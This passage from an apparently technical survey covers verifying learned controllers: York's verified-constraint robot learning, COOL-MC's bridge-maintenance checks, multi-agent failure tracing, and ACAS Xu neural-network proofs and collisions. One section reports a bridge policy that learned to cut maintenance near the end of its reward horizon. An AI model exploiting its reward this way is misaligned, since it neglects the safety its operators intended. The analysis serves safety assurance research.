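If the learned policy prevented 10% of the 15.8 monthly crashes near active signs, even a trial that alternated the two algorithms would need about 16 years to detect the difference. This assumes that crashes occur independently and that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Counting all of the roughly 148 monthly crashes in the state's main crash database would cut this to under two years, but only if the policy also prevented 10% of those, including the many that happen when the signs are inactive. Developers of such systems will therefore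 have to rely on intermediate measures such as missed warnings, and someone will have to show how well those measures predict crashes.

Driver behaviour limits what any algorithm can achieve here. Gu and Han found that compliance was lowest in the fast lane and lower among westbound drivers than eastbound ones. They recommend enforcement during congestion, because drivers who get used to ignoring the signs will weaken the whole system.

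### How decentralised the system is

Ding and Pournaras made a conditional case in 2026 for decentralised learning in critical infrastructure. The 67 agents on Interstate 24 instead learned centrally, training together in one simulator to produce one policy. On the road, one software system calculates all the speed limits in a fixed order, and a second program checks them centrally. Only the information is local, since each decision uses readings from two sensors and one neighbouring sign.

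The policy uses only local information, so it could be trained on eight signs and deployed on 67, but a fault can still affect more than one sign. If a bad sensor reading sets one sign to 30 mph, the mask forces reduced limits on the next three signs upstream. A flaw in the shared weights affects signs in both directions of the motorway.

Much of the assurance on Interstate 24 depends on the system's central parts, because the month of open-loop running and the acceptance tests apply to a single version that every sign then runs. If each sign kept learning from its own stretch of road, there would soon be 67 different policies, none of which the state had accepted, and each would change the conditions under which its neighbours had learned. The fixed rules could still keep the limits in the permitted form. For everything else, the operator would need a way to test the 67 changing policies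 together, or to stop them from changing until it had tested them.

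## Inspection robots and bridge maintenance: checking learned policies against a probabilistic model

A program can check that the signs on Interstate 24 never break the 10 mph rule, because the rule concerns only the numbers on the signs. Many other safety requirements depend on chance. A robot in a nuclear plant may suffer radiation damage on a given visit, and a bridge in fair condition may get worse this year. If engineers can assign a probability to each event, probabilistic model checking can compute how likely a policy is to end in damage.

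Assured Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning, a method from the University of York, uses probabilistic model checking before training to decide what the robots may do, while the tool COOL-MC uses it after training to examine the finished policy. All the results come from simulation.

### Computing the chance of damage

The engineer first writes the task as a Markov decision process, which is a Markov game with a single decision-maker. A team of robots fits this form if one plan determines all their actions.

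The engineer then writes the requirement as a formula, often in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). In PCTL, "the probability of damage stays below 0.05" becomes P<0.05 [F damaged], where F means "at some point in the future".

Suppose each visit to a hazardous room carries a 0.02 chance of damage. Let V(k) be the chance of damage when the robot still has k visits to make. With no visits left, V(0) = 0. Otherwise the robot is either damaged on the next visit or survives it and faces the remaining visits:

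V(k) = 0.02 + 0.98 × V(k − 1)

This gives 0.020 for one visit, 0.040 for two and 0.059 for three, so a limit of 0.05 allows two visits. Model checkers such as PRISM and Storm do this kind of calculation for every state of a model. If the robot has a choice, say between two doors with different exposure, the program keeps the action with the lowest chance of damage, so it produces a policy as well as a probability.

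The wording of the requirement matters when there are several robots. If the room needs three visits and the limit covers damage to any robot, no plan meets it, because the chance that some robot is damaged is 0.059 however the robots share the work. If the limit applies to each robot separately, a plan in which one robot makes two visits and the other makes one meets it, even though the chance that some robot is damaged is still 0.059.

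### Verified constraints first, learning second

Riley, Calinescu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Quantitative Verification for Assured Multi-Agent Policies*, introduced the York method with two robots that patrol a nuclear plant. Riley's thesis, which the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory sponsored, extends it to other tasks and divides it into four stages:

1. The engineers list what the robots must achieve, which hazards they face, and what each move costs.
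2. They build an abstract model that keeps only this information. Rooms become states and trips between rooms become actions, while the robots' exact paths across the floor disappear.
3. PRISM searches the model for plans that meet the requirements. It can return several, each of them Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other plan improves on one objective without doing worse on another. An engineer chooses one. If there are none, the engineers know that they should not deploy the system.
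4. The engineers delete from each robot's options every action that the chosen plan rules out. The robots then learn in a detailed simulator, using whatever options remain.

The restrictions apply both during and after learning. A robot can't choose a deleted action, however much reward it might bring, so safety no longer depends on setting the right penalty size.

In the 2021 example, two robots had to visit each of six rooms three times. One room was radioactive, and the risk of a visit depended on the hallways a robot used. Going in and out by the nearer hallway took 30 seconds and carried a risk of 0.03, while the longer route took 46 seconds and carried 0.07. The requirements were:

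- a probability of at least 0.8 that the robots complete all the visits;
- at least 35% battery charge remaining;
- a total damage risk of at most 0.20.

The risk limit was not very demanding, because the only way to exceed it in exactly three visits was to take the worst route every time, for a total risk of 0.21. Without constraints, the robots needed more than 150 of their 200 learning episodes before they completed the patrol consistently. Their final policy had the lowest possible risk, 0.09, but did not meet the battery requirement. With constraints, the robots stayed within the risk limit throughout and met the battery requirement from very early on.

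This result shows why the method handles several requirements together. Anyone comparing the policies only on radiation would have preferred the one that left a robot short of charge. Riley and colleagues treat low charge as a safety matter because someone may have to enter the plant to retrieve a robot with a flat battery.

### The later robot tests

The thesis covers more varied tasks. In the table, risk means the chances of damage or detection added up over one episode.

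| Simulated task | Robots | Risk limit | Risk with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant, 8 inspection points | 2 alike | 10% | About 7% |
| Nuclear plant, 6 inspection points | 2 alike | 20% | 10–15% in the final policies |
| Nuclear plant, 11 inspection points | 2 light, 1 shielded | 20% | About 11% by the end |
| Building with surveillance cameras, 9 rooms | 3 alike | 30% | Never above 30% |
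| Search of an unstable building, 7 rooms | 2 alike | 20% | Up to 20% |

Over five runs of 300 episodes in the plant with eight inspection points, the unconstrained robots repeatedly exceeded the 10% limit, even late in training, although their reward included a penalty for damage. The constrained robots stayed at about 7%. They used more battery than the unconstrained robots at first, but less from around episode 200.

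Riley tested three learning algorithms on the plant with six points, under the same constraints. All three stayed below the risk limit, but robots were still running out of battery as late as episode 60 with one algorithm and episode 130 with another. The method guarantees that the robots will respect the safety limits throughout learning, but it guarantees that they will complete the mission only once learning has settled. If a flat battery counts as a safety failure, as it did in 2021, engineers would have to finish the training in a simulator before the robots entered a plant.

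With three unequal robots, the model checker also divided up the work, giving the shielded robot short trips, almost all to radioactive points, and the two light robots the longer journeys. In the unstable building, the plan sent the two robots to mostly separate rooms, which greatly simplified what they had to learn. So the method achieves part of its safety by reducing how much the learned policies interact. This suits a patrol, where robots can work apart, but would help less with two robot arms that have to hold the same object.

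### Computing cost

Abstraction keeps the calculation manageable by, for example, reducing the unstable building's 264 floor positions to seven rooms. Even with such abstraction, two robots, eight inspection points and a count from zero to three for each point give up to 8² × 4⁸ (about 4.2 million) joint states. A third robot would raise this to about 34 million.

Riley ran the experiments on one computer with 32 GB of memory. The evaluation chapters report the number of learning episodes used but not the model checker's running time, so they do not show how large a team the method could handle in practice.

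Changes to the building create more work, because the engineers must correct the model, verify it again and retrain the robots. In one test, passages opened and closed after training. Robots retrained from scratch needed about 1,000 episodes to collect all six targets reliably. Robots that kept what they had learned about rooms where the plan was unchanged needed about 350.

### What the guarantee depends on

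The proof applies to the abstract model, and both publications state that the guarantee fails if that model omits or misdescribes something relevant. A small error can be enough. If the true chance of damage per visit is 0.03 instead of 0.02, the plan's two visits carry a risk of 0.059, which exceeds the 0.05 limit that the plan met in the model.

Riley's models also greatly simplify chance. The program that generates them gives every move a probability of 1, so a robot in the model always reaches its intended destination. Each risky move adds a fixed number to a running total. If the individual numbers are right, the total is never lower than the true chance of at least one damaging event, which makes it a cautious estimate. But the model leaves out events such as a blocked doorway that keeps a robot waiting in the radioactive room.

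Riley measured risk in the simulator by adding up the probabilities assigned to the risky moves that the robots made, so the experiments could not have shown that those probabilities were wrong. The steady 7% shows that the robots obeyed the constraints, but it is not independent evidence that radiation would damage them 7% of the time. That would require measurements of dose and electronic failures in a real plant.

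An extension of the method lets the robots correct the model during operation. The software then repeats the verification and updates the constraints. This avoids waiting for an engineer, but the robots must be able to recognise every hazard. If a faulty sensor misses radiation in a new corridor, the robots will record the corridor as safe in the model, and the model checker will then produce a valid proof based on that error.

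### COOL-MC and three ageing bridges

*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) works in the opposite order, training a policy first and then computing what it will do. Its example is a network of three bridges, each with a condition rating from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent), following the scale US bridge inspectors use. Every year the policy chooses an action for each bridge: nothing (costing 0 units), minor maintenance (1), major maintenance (2) or replacement (4). The bridges share a budget of 10 units for every four years, and unspent money does not carry over.

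A single neural network takes all three ratings as input and chooses actions for all three bridges, whereas Riley's work uses teams of learners. Here, no other learner changes its behaviour during training, so the problem of a shifting environment does not arise.

The full model has 156,579 states and about 50.9 million transitions. Fixing the policy leaves only one action in each state and makes many states unreachable. COOL-MC follows the policy from the starting conditions and builds only the reachable states and transitions. For the main safety question, there were 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions. COOL-MC then passes this smaller model to Storm. The table shows the results for a 20-year period that begins with all three bridges in good condition or better.

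| Event at any time in 20 years | Probability under the trained policy | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| A bridge fails | 3.55% | 51 seconds |
| A bridge reaches critical condition | 11.9% | 20 seconds |
| A bridge reaches poor condition | 36.2% | 7 seconds |
| The budget reaches zero | 0.000117% | 57 seconds |

These figures are exact for the model, which is an advantage over testing when events are rare. A tester simulating 20-year histories would see the budget reach zero in about one of every 855,000.

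Storm also solved the full model and found that the lowest achievable probability was zero for each event. Gross describes the policy's failure probability as slightly above this minimum. A one in 28 chance of losing a bridge within 20 years would be alarming for a real network, but this figure can't be used to estimate the risk to real bridges because most of the deterioration rates are invented. At this size, an engineer could also use the model checker's best plan instead of training a policy. COOL-MC would become useful on networks too large to solve in full, provided the part of the model that the policy can reach stays small enough to check.

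The method also requires discrete states and actions, such as whole-number ratings, and a policy that decides from the current state alone. It assumes that inspectors' ratings are correct, although trained inspectors can differ by several points on the same component. As with testing, a retrained policy would have to be checked again.

### What the explanations revealed about the budget

COOL-MC can also change the policy's inputs or actions and then recompute the probabilities. In the most useful of these experiments, Gross altered the "year" input so that the policy always received a date from the last four years of the 20-year period. The probability of a bridge failure rose from 3.55% to 7.5%.

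The policy had learned to maintain the bridges less as the end of the 20-year period approached. Its reward counted the years without a failure and subtracted maintenance costs, so a collapse in year 18 reduced it very little and a collapse in year 21 had no effect, even though a real bridge would still have to carry traffic then. The original figure of 3.55% could not reveal this problem because it covers the same 20 years.

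Gross also fixed the input for the current year of the four-year budget cycle. The chance of emptying the budget was lowest when this input was always set to the first year and about 34 times higher when it was always set to the third. It was low again for the fourth year. A planner who knew that unspent money was about to lapse would spend more freely in the fourth year, so the policy responds to the budget cycle but doesn't use it well. Each check took 30 to 42 minutes, far longer than the original verification.

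In another test, Gross replaced every minor repair with a major one, and the chance of emptying the budget rose about 19-fold, though only to one in 45,000. Gross concludes that the policy's careful spending depends on cheap minor repairs. Substituting major maintenance for every full bridge replacement left the failure probability unchanged at 3.55%, so full replacements do not make the policy less likely to fail in this model.

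The budget results may not reflect careful spending. The policy's most common choice costs 4 units, so two such years reduce the budget from 10 to 2, which is too little for a third. If the policy chooses the same action again, the simulator substitutes the first affordable action on its list, which is to do nothing on any bridge. The budget then stays at 2 and never reaches zero, but the bridges go without maintenance. Gross reports that the policy never chooses to do nothing everywhere, but that describes its choices before any substitution. The paper does not report how often substitutions occur, and they might account for some of the failures. An engineer could find out by computing the probability that the policy chooses an action that exceeds the remaining budget.

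### Which bridge the policy responds to

Saliency measures how strongly a network's output changes when one input changes slightly. Gross computed it for each input and found that the policy responded more to the condition of bridge 1 than to that of bridge 2 or bridge 3. When bridge 2 was in the worst condition, bridge 1's rating still had a larger effect than bridge 2's. When bridge 3 was in the worst condition, its rating ranked sixth in saliency among the seven inputs.

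Saliency alone cannot establish that this apparently serious bias causes harm. In another test, Gross reduced bridge 1's ten-point rating to three broad levels, and the failure probability barely changed, from 3.547% to 3.542%. Precise information about bridge 1 therefore makes almost no difference to safety, even though the policy's output is sensitive to that bridge. Repeating the test with bridges 2 and 3, or computing a separate failure probability for each bridge, would show whether the policy neglects one of them.

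### Tracing a failure to the agent that started it

When several learned agents fail together, the first to behave strangely may be reacting to another agent's mistake. *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shefin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding Patient-0, the original source of the failure.

The method first looks for the moment when each agent's decisions become fragile. Let o be the agent's observation, a the action its policy prefers there, and J(o) = −log π(a | o), which is small when the policy strongly favours a. The software adds a small disturbance η to the observation and calculates

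J(o + η) − [J(o) + ∇J(o) · η].

The part in square brackets is a straight-line prediction of the new value. A large error means the policy is in a region where small changes in what the agent observes can sharply change its decision. The software compares the error with the agent's normal range in fault-free runs and treats the first agent to exceed its range as the suspect.

The next stage uses the critic from training to check whether another agent, B, caused the problem in the suspect, A. The slope of the critic's reward estimate with respect to B's action indicates how strongly B affects A, and the curvature indicates whether the effect grows or fades as B deviates further. The software adds up B's recent instability over the steps where the effect grows. It then moves from the suspect to the agent with the strongest influence by this measure and repeats the search until it finds no further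 source.

In one simulated episode with five agents, the researchers disturbed agent 3 from steps 5 to 8. Agent 1 set off the first alarm at step 7, and the second stage correctly traced the failure to agent 3.

Shefin and colleagues tested the method on agents trained with two algorithms, MADDPG and HATRPO. The tests used Simple Spread, in which agents move to a set of landmarks, and a StarCraft II battle with three units on each side. The researchers caused the failures by making one agent take its worst available action.

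| Test | Training algorithm | First alarm names the source | Correct after tracing back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | MADDPG | 95.7% | 98.6% |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | HATRPO | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents | MADDPG | 88.1% | 92.8% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents | HATRPO | 98.9% | 99.2% |
| StarCraft II, 3 agents | MADDPG | 84.0% | 88.2% |
| StarCraft II, 3 agents | HATRPO | 94.8% | 98.3% |

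The first alarm usually comes from the source, so most of the accuracy comes from the simpler stage. Tracing back helps most with MADDPG, but even there it corrected only 40% of the cases in the five-agent test in which an affected agent set off the alarm before the source did.

The method also draws a graph of how the failure spread, but the evidence for this part is weaker. The researchers disturbed agents when the graph's measures predicted a strong effect on a teammate and when the measures predicted a weak one. Disturbances with a predicted strong effect caused longer instability in 71% to 82% of comparisons in Simple Spread, but in only 55% to 60% in StarCraft, compared with about 50% from guessing.

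### Explanations for approval and for accident investigation

Riley's room-by-room plan suits an engineer who must approve a system, because the engineer can read it before training begins and the robots cannot depart from it afterwards. COOL-MC's test of the final years is also useful, because it identifies a condition under which the policy becomes more dangerous and shows how much more dangerous it becomes. The engineer could refuse approval, ask for a reward without an artificial end date, and repeat the test on the new policy.

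Saliency rankings are a weaker basis for a decision because they show which inputs are influential but not whether their influence is harmful. Shapley values, which Shefin and colleagues discuss as an existing way to explain teams, have a similar limitation. They divide the team's reward among its agents according to what each contributed, but an agent that contributes a lot on average may still cause a rare accident.

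An investigator could use the failure-tracing method to decide where to look first. In the hardest test, it identified the wrong agent about one time in eight, so its result cannot settle which agent was responsible. The investigator could check the result by replaying the incident in a simulator with the suspected agent's actions corrected. If the engineers have not kept the critic, they can fit a new one from recorded runs, as Shefin and colleagues show, but those records must include the full state and every agent's actions.

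The method also assumes that each failure has one source. This assumption does not hold for the two hospital robots that collided because each had learned to expect a cautious partner, or for ten robots that run the same network and misread the same reflection. The software could still identify whichever robot crossed its threshold first as the source, and an investigator who accepted that result would repair one robot when the fault lay in how the team was trained.

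## Collision avoidance for uncrewed aircraft: proving properties of neural networks

COOL-MC can list every state of its bridge network because condition ratings are whole numbers. In collision avoidance, however, the distance between two aircraft, their headings and their speeds vary continuously, so a proof about a neural network that takes them as inputs has to cover infinitely many combinations. Researchers have developed such proofs largely on one example, a set of small networks for ACAS Xu, the version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for uncrewed aircraft.

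The networks are a research prototype, and the evidence about them comes from proofs and simulation. Each encounter involves only one learned controller. In the main analysis, the other aircraft, the intruder, flies straight ahead.

### From a lookup table to 45 networks

Every second, ACAS Xu issues one of five advisories. It can call for a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong turn (3 degrees per second) to either side, or report "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is necessary. The choice depends on seven inputs:

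- the distance to the intruder;
- the direction of the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading;
- the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own;
- the aircraft's own speed;
- the intruder's speed;
- the time until the two aircraft are no longer separated in height;
- the previous advisory.

The original system uses a large table of scores rather than a neural network. To score every advisory in advance, its designers described encounters as a Markov decision process and used dynamic programming, the same kind of step-by-step calculation that gave the robot's chance of damage in the nuclear plant. In flight, the software looks up the current situation in the table and issues the advisory with the best score.

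*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) reports that the table takes up over 2 GB, too much for older aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 networks to reproduce its scores, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until height separation is lost. Each network takes the other five inputs and has six layers of 50 units, with about 13,000 adjustable parameters. Together the networks need about 3 MB. This is supervised learning, because the correct outputs were available during training.

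The ACAS Xu standard, which the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published around the end of 2020, uses the tables. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was exploring the 45 networks, but the networks remained an alternative design. ACAS Xu has flown in demonstrations on NASA's Ikhana aircraft, according to *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). Because the networks can differ from the tables they were trained to copy, experience with the tables is not evidence about the networks.

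### Bounding a network's output

Each unit in the networks computes relu(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Two such units are enough to show the difficulty:

y = relu(2x − 1) − relu(x), for x from 0 to 1.

Suppose safety requires y to stay below 0.2. Testing a thousand values of x would leave the values in between unchecked, even if no violation were found, whereas interval bounds cover them all. Since 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The second unit's output also lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between −1 and 1.

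That range is correct but too wide to settle the question. The calculation allows the first unit to output 1 while the second outputs 0, which would require x to be 1 and 0 at once. Splitting the range at x = 0.5, where the first unit switches on, removes the problem:

- From 0 to 0.5, the first unit outputs 0, so y = −x, which runs from 0 down to −0.5.
- From 0.5 to 1, the first unit outputs 2x − 1, so y = (2x − 1) − x = x − 1, which runs from −0.5 up to 0.

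The true range is therefore −0.5 to 0, and the requirement holds for every x. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so splitting every one would produce up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Newer tools postpone much of this splitting by bounding each unit's output between two straight lines. In the example, relu(2x − 1) lies between x − 0.5 and x. The second unit's output is exactly x, so subtracting it shows that the difference lies between −0.5 and 0, without any splitting. The bounds are exact here, which is unusual. In a deep network they get looser from layer to layer, and the tool still has to split some units to get a usable answer.

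### Reluplex and the first ACAS Xu proofs

*Reluplex* (2017), by Katz and colleagues, introduced a solver that could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods. It extends simplex, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that each unit has two possible cases and the number of combinations grows quickly, so Reluplex splits a unit into its cases only when it has to. Until then, it allows a unit's input and output to be inconsistent and tries to repair the mismatch.

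For the two-unit network, the solver would look for a counterexample, meaning an x from 0 to 1 for which y is at least 0.2. The search could go like this:

1. The solver treats the first unit's output, f, as a free number. Choosing x = 0.5 and f = 0.7 gives y = 0.2, which is what it was looking for.
2. But at x = 0.5 the unit's input is 0, so f should be 0. Correcting f lowers y to −0.5. Changing x to 0.85 instead, so that the input matches f = 0.7, lowers y to −0.15.
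3. Since neither repair works, the solver splits the unit. With the unit off, y = −x. With it on, y = x − 1. Neither can reach 0.2, so there is no counterexample and the property holds.

One of the ACAS Xu properties requires the network to command a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The formal version defines "straight ahead" as a range of angles and also sets ranges for distance and speed. The solver then searches those ranges for any input for which "clear of conflict" gets the best score.

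Four of the ten properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each, which makes 186 checks. The original checks took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools have since completed all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per check. The properties hold in 139 checks and fail in 47. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, took about two seconds on each of the first ten checks in the published results.

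A failed check produces a specific input for which the network breaks the rule, and engineers can replay that input. The failure does not necessarily mean that two aircraft would collide, because a later advisory might correct the mistake.

### What the 2026 tools can and cannot check

VNN-COMP is the field's main comparison of verification tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 edition, which seven tools finished. Thirteen took part in 2026. α,β-CROWN won both times, and in 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main track, or 94%. The table shows a few of its results.

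| Network's task | Adjustable numbers | Inputs | Checks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advisories | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Estimating the remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 of 62 |
| Image recognition, VGG-16 | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |
| Image recognition, small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

A network's size alone does not determine how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is about 10,000 times larger than an ACAS Xu network, but its properties concern small changes to particular images, some to a single pixel, whereas an ACAS Xu property can cover a large share of all possible encounters. The transformers are small but use operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines. In another set, developers had trained the image classifiers specifically to make proofs easier, yet α,β-CROWN solved only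 38 of the 60 checks.

In their survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) say that the complexity that makes learned robot policies capable also seems to limit how much confidence anyone can establish in them. ACAS Xu avoids this problem partly because its networks take five numbers as input rather than a camera image.

The verifiers can have bugs too. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Competitors lose 150 points for a wrong answer and gain 10 for a right one. α,β-CROWN had one wrong or unsupported answer. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

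Anyone can check a claim that a property fails by running the network on the claimed counterexample, but a wrong claim that a property holds may go unnoticed. One tool, ACT, reported that all 200 of the transformer properties hold, while no other tool could settle more than 123. The organisers of that test had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so it was poorly suited to catching a false proof. ACT may be right, but an aviation authority would want independent evidence. As a long-term goal, Ladner and colleagues propose requiring every tool to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check.

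### Right advice and safe flight

Even a correct proof of all ten properties would support only the narrowest of three claims:

- **Advice.** For every input in a stated set, the network gives acceptable advice.
- **One encounter.** An aircraft that follows the network's advice from second to second stays clear of one intruder.
- **Shared airspace.** Several aircraft that all carry the system stay clear of one another.

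Engineers call a proof about advice open-loop because it examines a single run of the network. A proof about an encounter is closed-loop because it has to follow the whole encounter, in which each turn changes the positions of the aircraft and the new positions change the network's next input. The difference matters because a network could obey the rule about an intruder straight ahead by alternating left and right turns, and the aircraft would hardly leave its original path.

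### Collisions under ideal conditions

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the 45 networks prevent collisions at all the speeds and angles they were designed for. To make the problem as easy as they reasonably could, they assumed that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft turns exactly as advised and without delay, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder never turns. A real system has to cope with much harder conditions, but it should at least be safe under these.

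The method works backwards from a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no separation in height. It divides all such situations into 1,267,200 small groups by position, speed, heading, previous advisory and whether the height difference is changing. For each group, a program calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and runs the networks to check whether they would have issued the advisory that leads to the collision. If so, it goes back another second. If it reaches a point where the aircraft are still more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, the system has failed to prevent the collision despite having the whole encounter to do so.

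The program rounds positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks, to keep the number of cases finite. Because the rounding might cause some of the collisions it finds, Bak and Tran replayed each one on the original networks with exact inputs.

They found real collisions, usually in less than a minute of computing. In one, the intruder approaches from behind, and the aircraft is already moving out of the intruder's path when the networks command a turn that brings it back. In another, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's direction passes from −180 to +180 degrees. Both angles describe the same direction, but the network receives them as opposite ends of a scale.

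Developers often judge a collision-avoidance system by comparing the number of simulated collisions with and without it. A system can reduce that number and still cause collisions that would not have happened otherwise, as the case with the intruder behind shows.

Bak and Tran could prove safety only for part of the speed range. They showed that the version with rounded inputs has no collisions if the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 590 to 710 knots), which is well above the cruising speed of an airliner. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, they found another collision using the original networks.

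The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on, each at 1,200 feet per second, would cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in about 0.4 seconds, so they could pass through it between two checks. Bak and Tran note that standard methods could cover the time between checks by enlarging the sets of positions.

Random simulation would have found some of these failures but not others. For aircraft at the same height, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced about 17 collisions on average, or one in 88,000. For aircraft whose height difference was changing, there was about one collision in 21 million encounters. In 150 million simulated encounters of this second type, the fastest aircraft to collide was flying at 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search found the collision at 964 feet per second.

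Proofs for simpler systems have succeeded. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* verifies VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, two open-source imitations of early versions of ACAS X. Bak and Tran describe one proof for HorizontalCAS that used smaller networks and a single fixed speed for each aircraft, and still took 227 hours of processor time. With the same two speeds, Bak and Tran's own method proved the rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in about a minute, but the collisions appear once the speeds can vary.

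### Several equipped aircraft

None of these proofs shows that aircraft equipped with collision-avoidance systems are safe around one another. Bak and Tran assume that the intruder flies straight, but an intruder with its own system would turn.

Two equipped aircraft that meet head-on have the same coordination problem as the two robots at the corridor crossing. If one turns right and the other left, both move to the same side and could still collide. Even if their networks are identical, a small sensor error could make one of them turn the other way. With TCAS, the system on today's airliners, aircraft coordinate their climbs and descents by radio, so that one aircraft's choice rules out a conflicting choice by the other. A proof for equipped drones would have to cover such messages, including what happens when one is late or lost.

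The calculation would also grow if both aircraft received advisories. With a passive intruder, the program works backwards through up to five possible earlier advisories at each step, or about 10 million sequences over ten seconds. With advisories for both aircraft, there are 25 combinations at each step and about 95 trillion sequences. The networks would rule out most of these sequences, but the program would have to establish which ones.

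The networks' inputs describe only one intruder, so to handle a third aircraft, the designers would have to add a rule for combining the advice about each intruder. A proof about a single intruder would not cover the combined advice.

### Objections to proofs about networks

People have to think of the properties to verify, and ten rules about advisories cannot anticipate every dangerous mistake. None of them covers a direction that jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. The closed-loop requirement, "no collision", is much harder to get wrong because it covers every cause, including those nobody has imagined. Engineers can also derive properties from data. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* describes checks on regions of inputs that should all receive the same advisory. The solver proved 125 regions safe against any wrong advisory and another 52 safe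 against particular wrong advisories. For ACAS Xu, the original table could serve as the specification, although a network that matched it perfectly would also reproduce its mistakes.

Checking more properties also reveals more faults. The 2026 competition added 50 checks called "monotonic ACAS Xu", and four tools showed that all 50 fail. The organisers had not yet published a description of these properties, but the name suggests that an output should move in only one direction as an input, such as the distance to the intruder, increases. Whether the failures matter for safety depends on their size and whether they ever change the advisory.

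**Real sensors are not exact.** Open-loop proofs can easily allow for sensor error, because the property already covers a range of inputs and engineers can widen it by the largest expected error. Closed-loop proofs are harder, because the error can differ every second and the range of possible positions grows. The method used for HorizontalCAS can include sensor errors, inexact turns and pilot delay, but only with the simplifications described above. Ordinary sensor error cannot explain the collisions Bak and Tran found, because they occurred even with perfect sensors.

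**Many verifiers reason about exact arithmetic, but the aircraft's computer rounds numbers.** If two advisories have almost the same score, the computer may not issue the one that the proof covers. Rounding also affected the competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated a property's limits, so one tool could prove the property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required every counterexample's input to meet the limits exactly and checked its output with one fixed version of the software. They acknowledge that borderline cases may still give different results on another system.

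Engineers can reduce the risk by proving a stronger property, that the correct advisory's score leads every other score by more than any possible rounding error. They could also build the system to use Bak and Tran's rounded inputs. The network would then behave like a large lookup table, and engineers could run every entry on the aircraft's onboard computer, but the advice would be slightly coarser.

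**The networks are tiny.** Rounding the inputs helps here as well, because the method only has to run the network, whatever its size or type. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of inputs. Five inputs with 100 possible values each give 10 billion combinations, and ten such inputs give 10²⁰. The method therefore does not work for a drone that steers by camera.

### What aviation authorities ask for

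Conventional aviation software standards call for engineers to trace each part of a program to a requirement. Engineers cannot do this for the individual weights in a neural network, so aviation authorities are writing new guidance.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work alongside them under human oversight. Developers have to define the operating conditions, show that the training and test data represent them, estimate the network's performance on new data, and verify both the trained network and the software that runs it. Formal methods can supply part of this evidence, but EASA does not generally require them. In November 2025 the agency opened a formal proposal for detailed specifications for comment, which is not binding until adopted.

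SAE International and EUROCAE have been working on a joint standard (ARP6983/ED-324) for developing and certifying aviation products that contain machine learning. It was still a draft at the end of 2025, and both it and EASA's proposal may have advanced since. In its 2024 roadmap on AI safety, the FAA distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn in use, and favours an incremental approach that starts with lower-risk applications.

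The network proofs above require the developer to give the regulator access to the weights. Without that access, a regulator would have to judge recorded behaviour. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) tested an approach in which the regulator writes rules about behaviour over time and a program scores recorded runs against them. One test used 100 runs of a learned driver in a racing game. Retraining in response to the scores improved average performance on all six rules tested across two settings, but reduced the worst violation on only three. A hundred runs would also be very unlikely to reveal a failure that occurs once in 88,000 encounters.

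The early drafts of ARP6983/ED-324 concentrated on supervised learning that ends before deployment. The ACAS Xu networks fit that description, and their developers can compare every output with the lookup table that the networks approximate. Agents that learn by trial and error have no table of right answers, so their developers would have to show separately that the reward led to safe behaviour.

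## Teams of drones: filtering learned actions before they are carried out

When engineers cannot prove that a learned policy always acts safely, they can add a runtime safety filter, which checks each action just before the machine carries it out and replaces any that are unsafe. On Interstate 24, such a filter uses a few fixed rules to correct the speed-limit signs. A filter for drones must also account for how fast the aircraft are moving and how hard they can brake, because the safety of an action depends on both.

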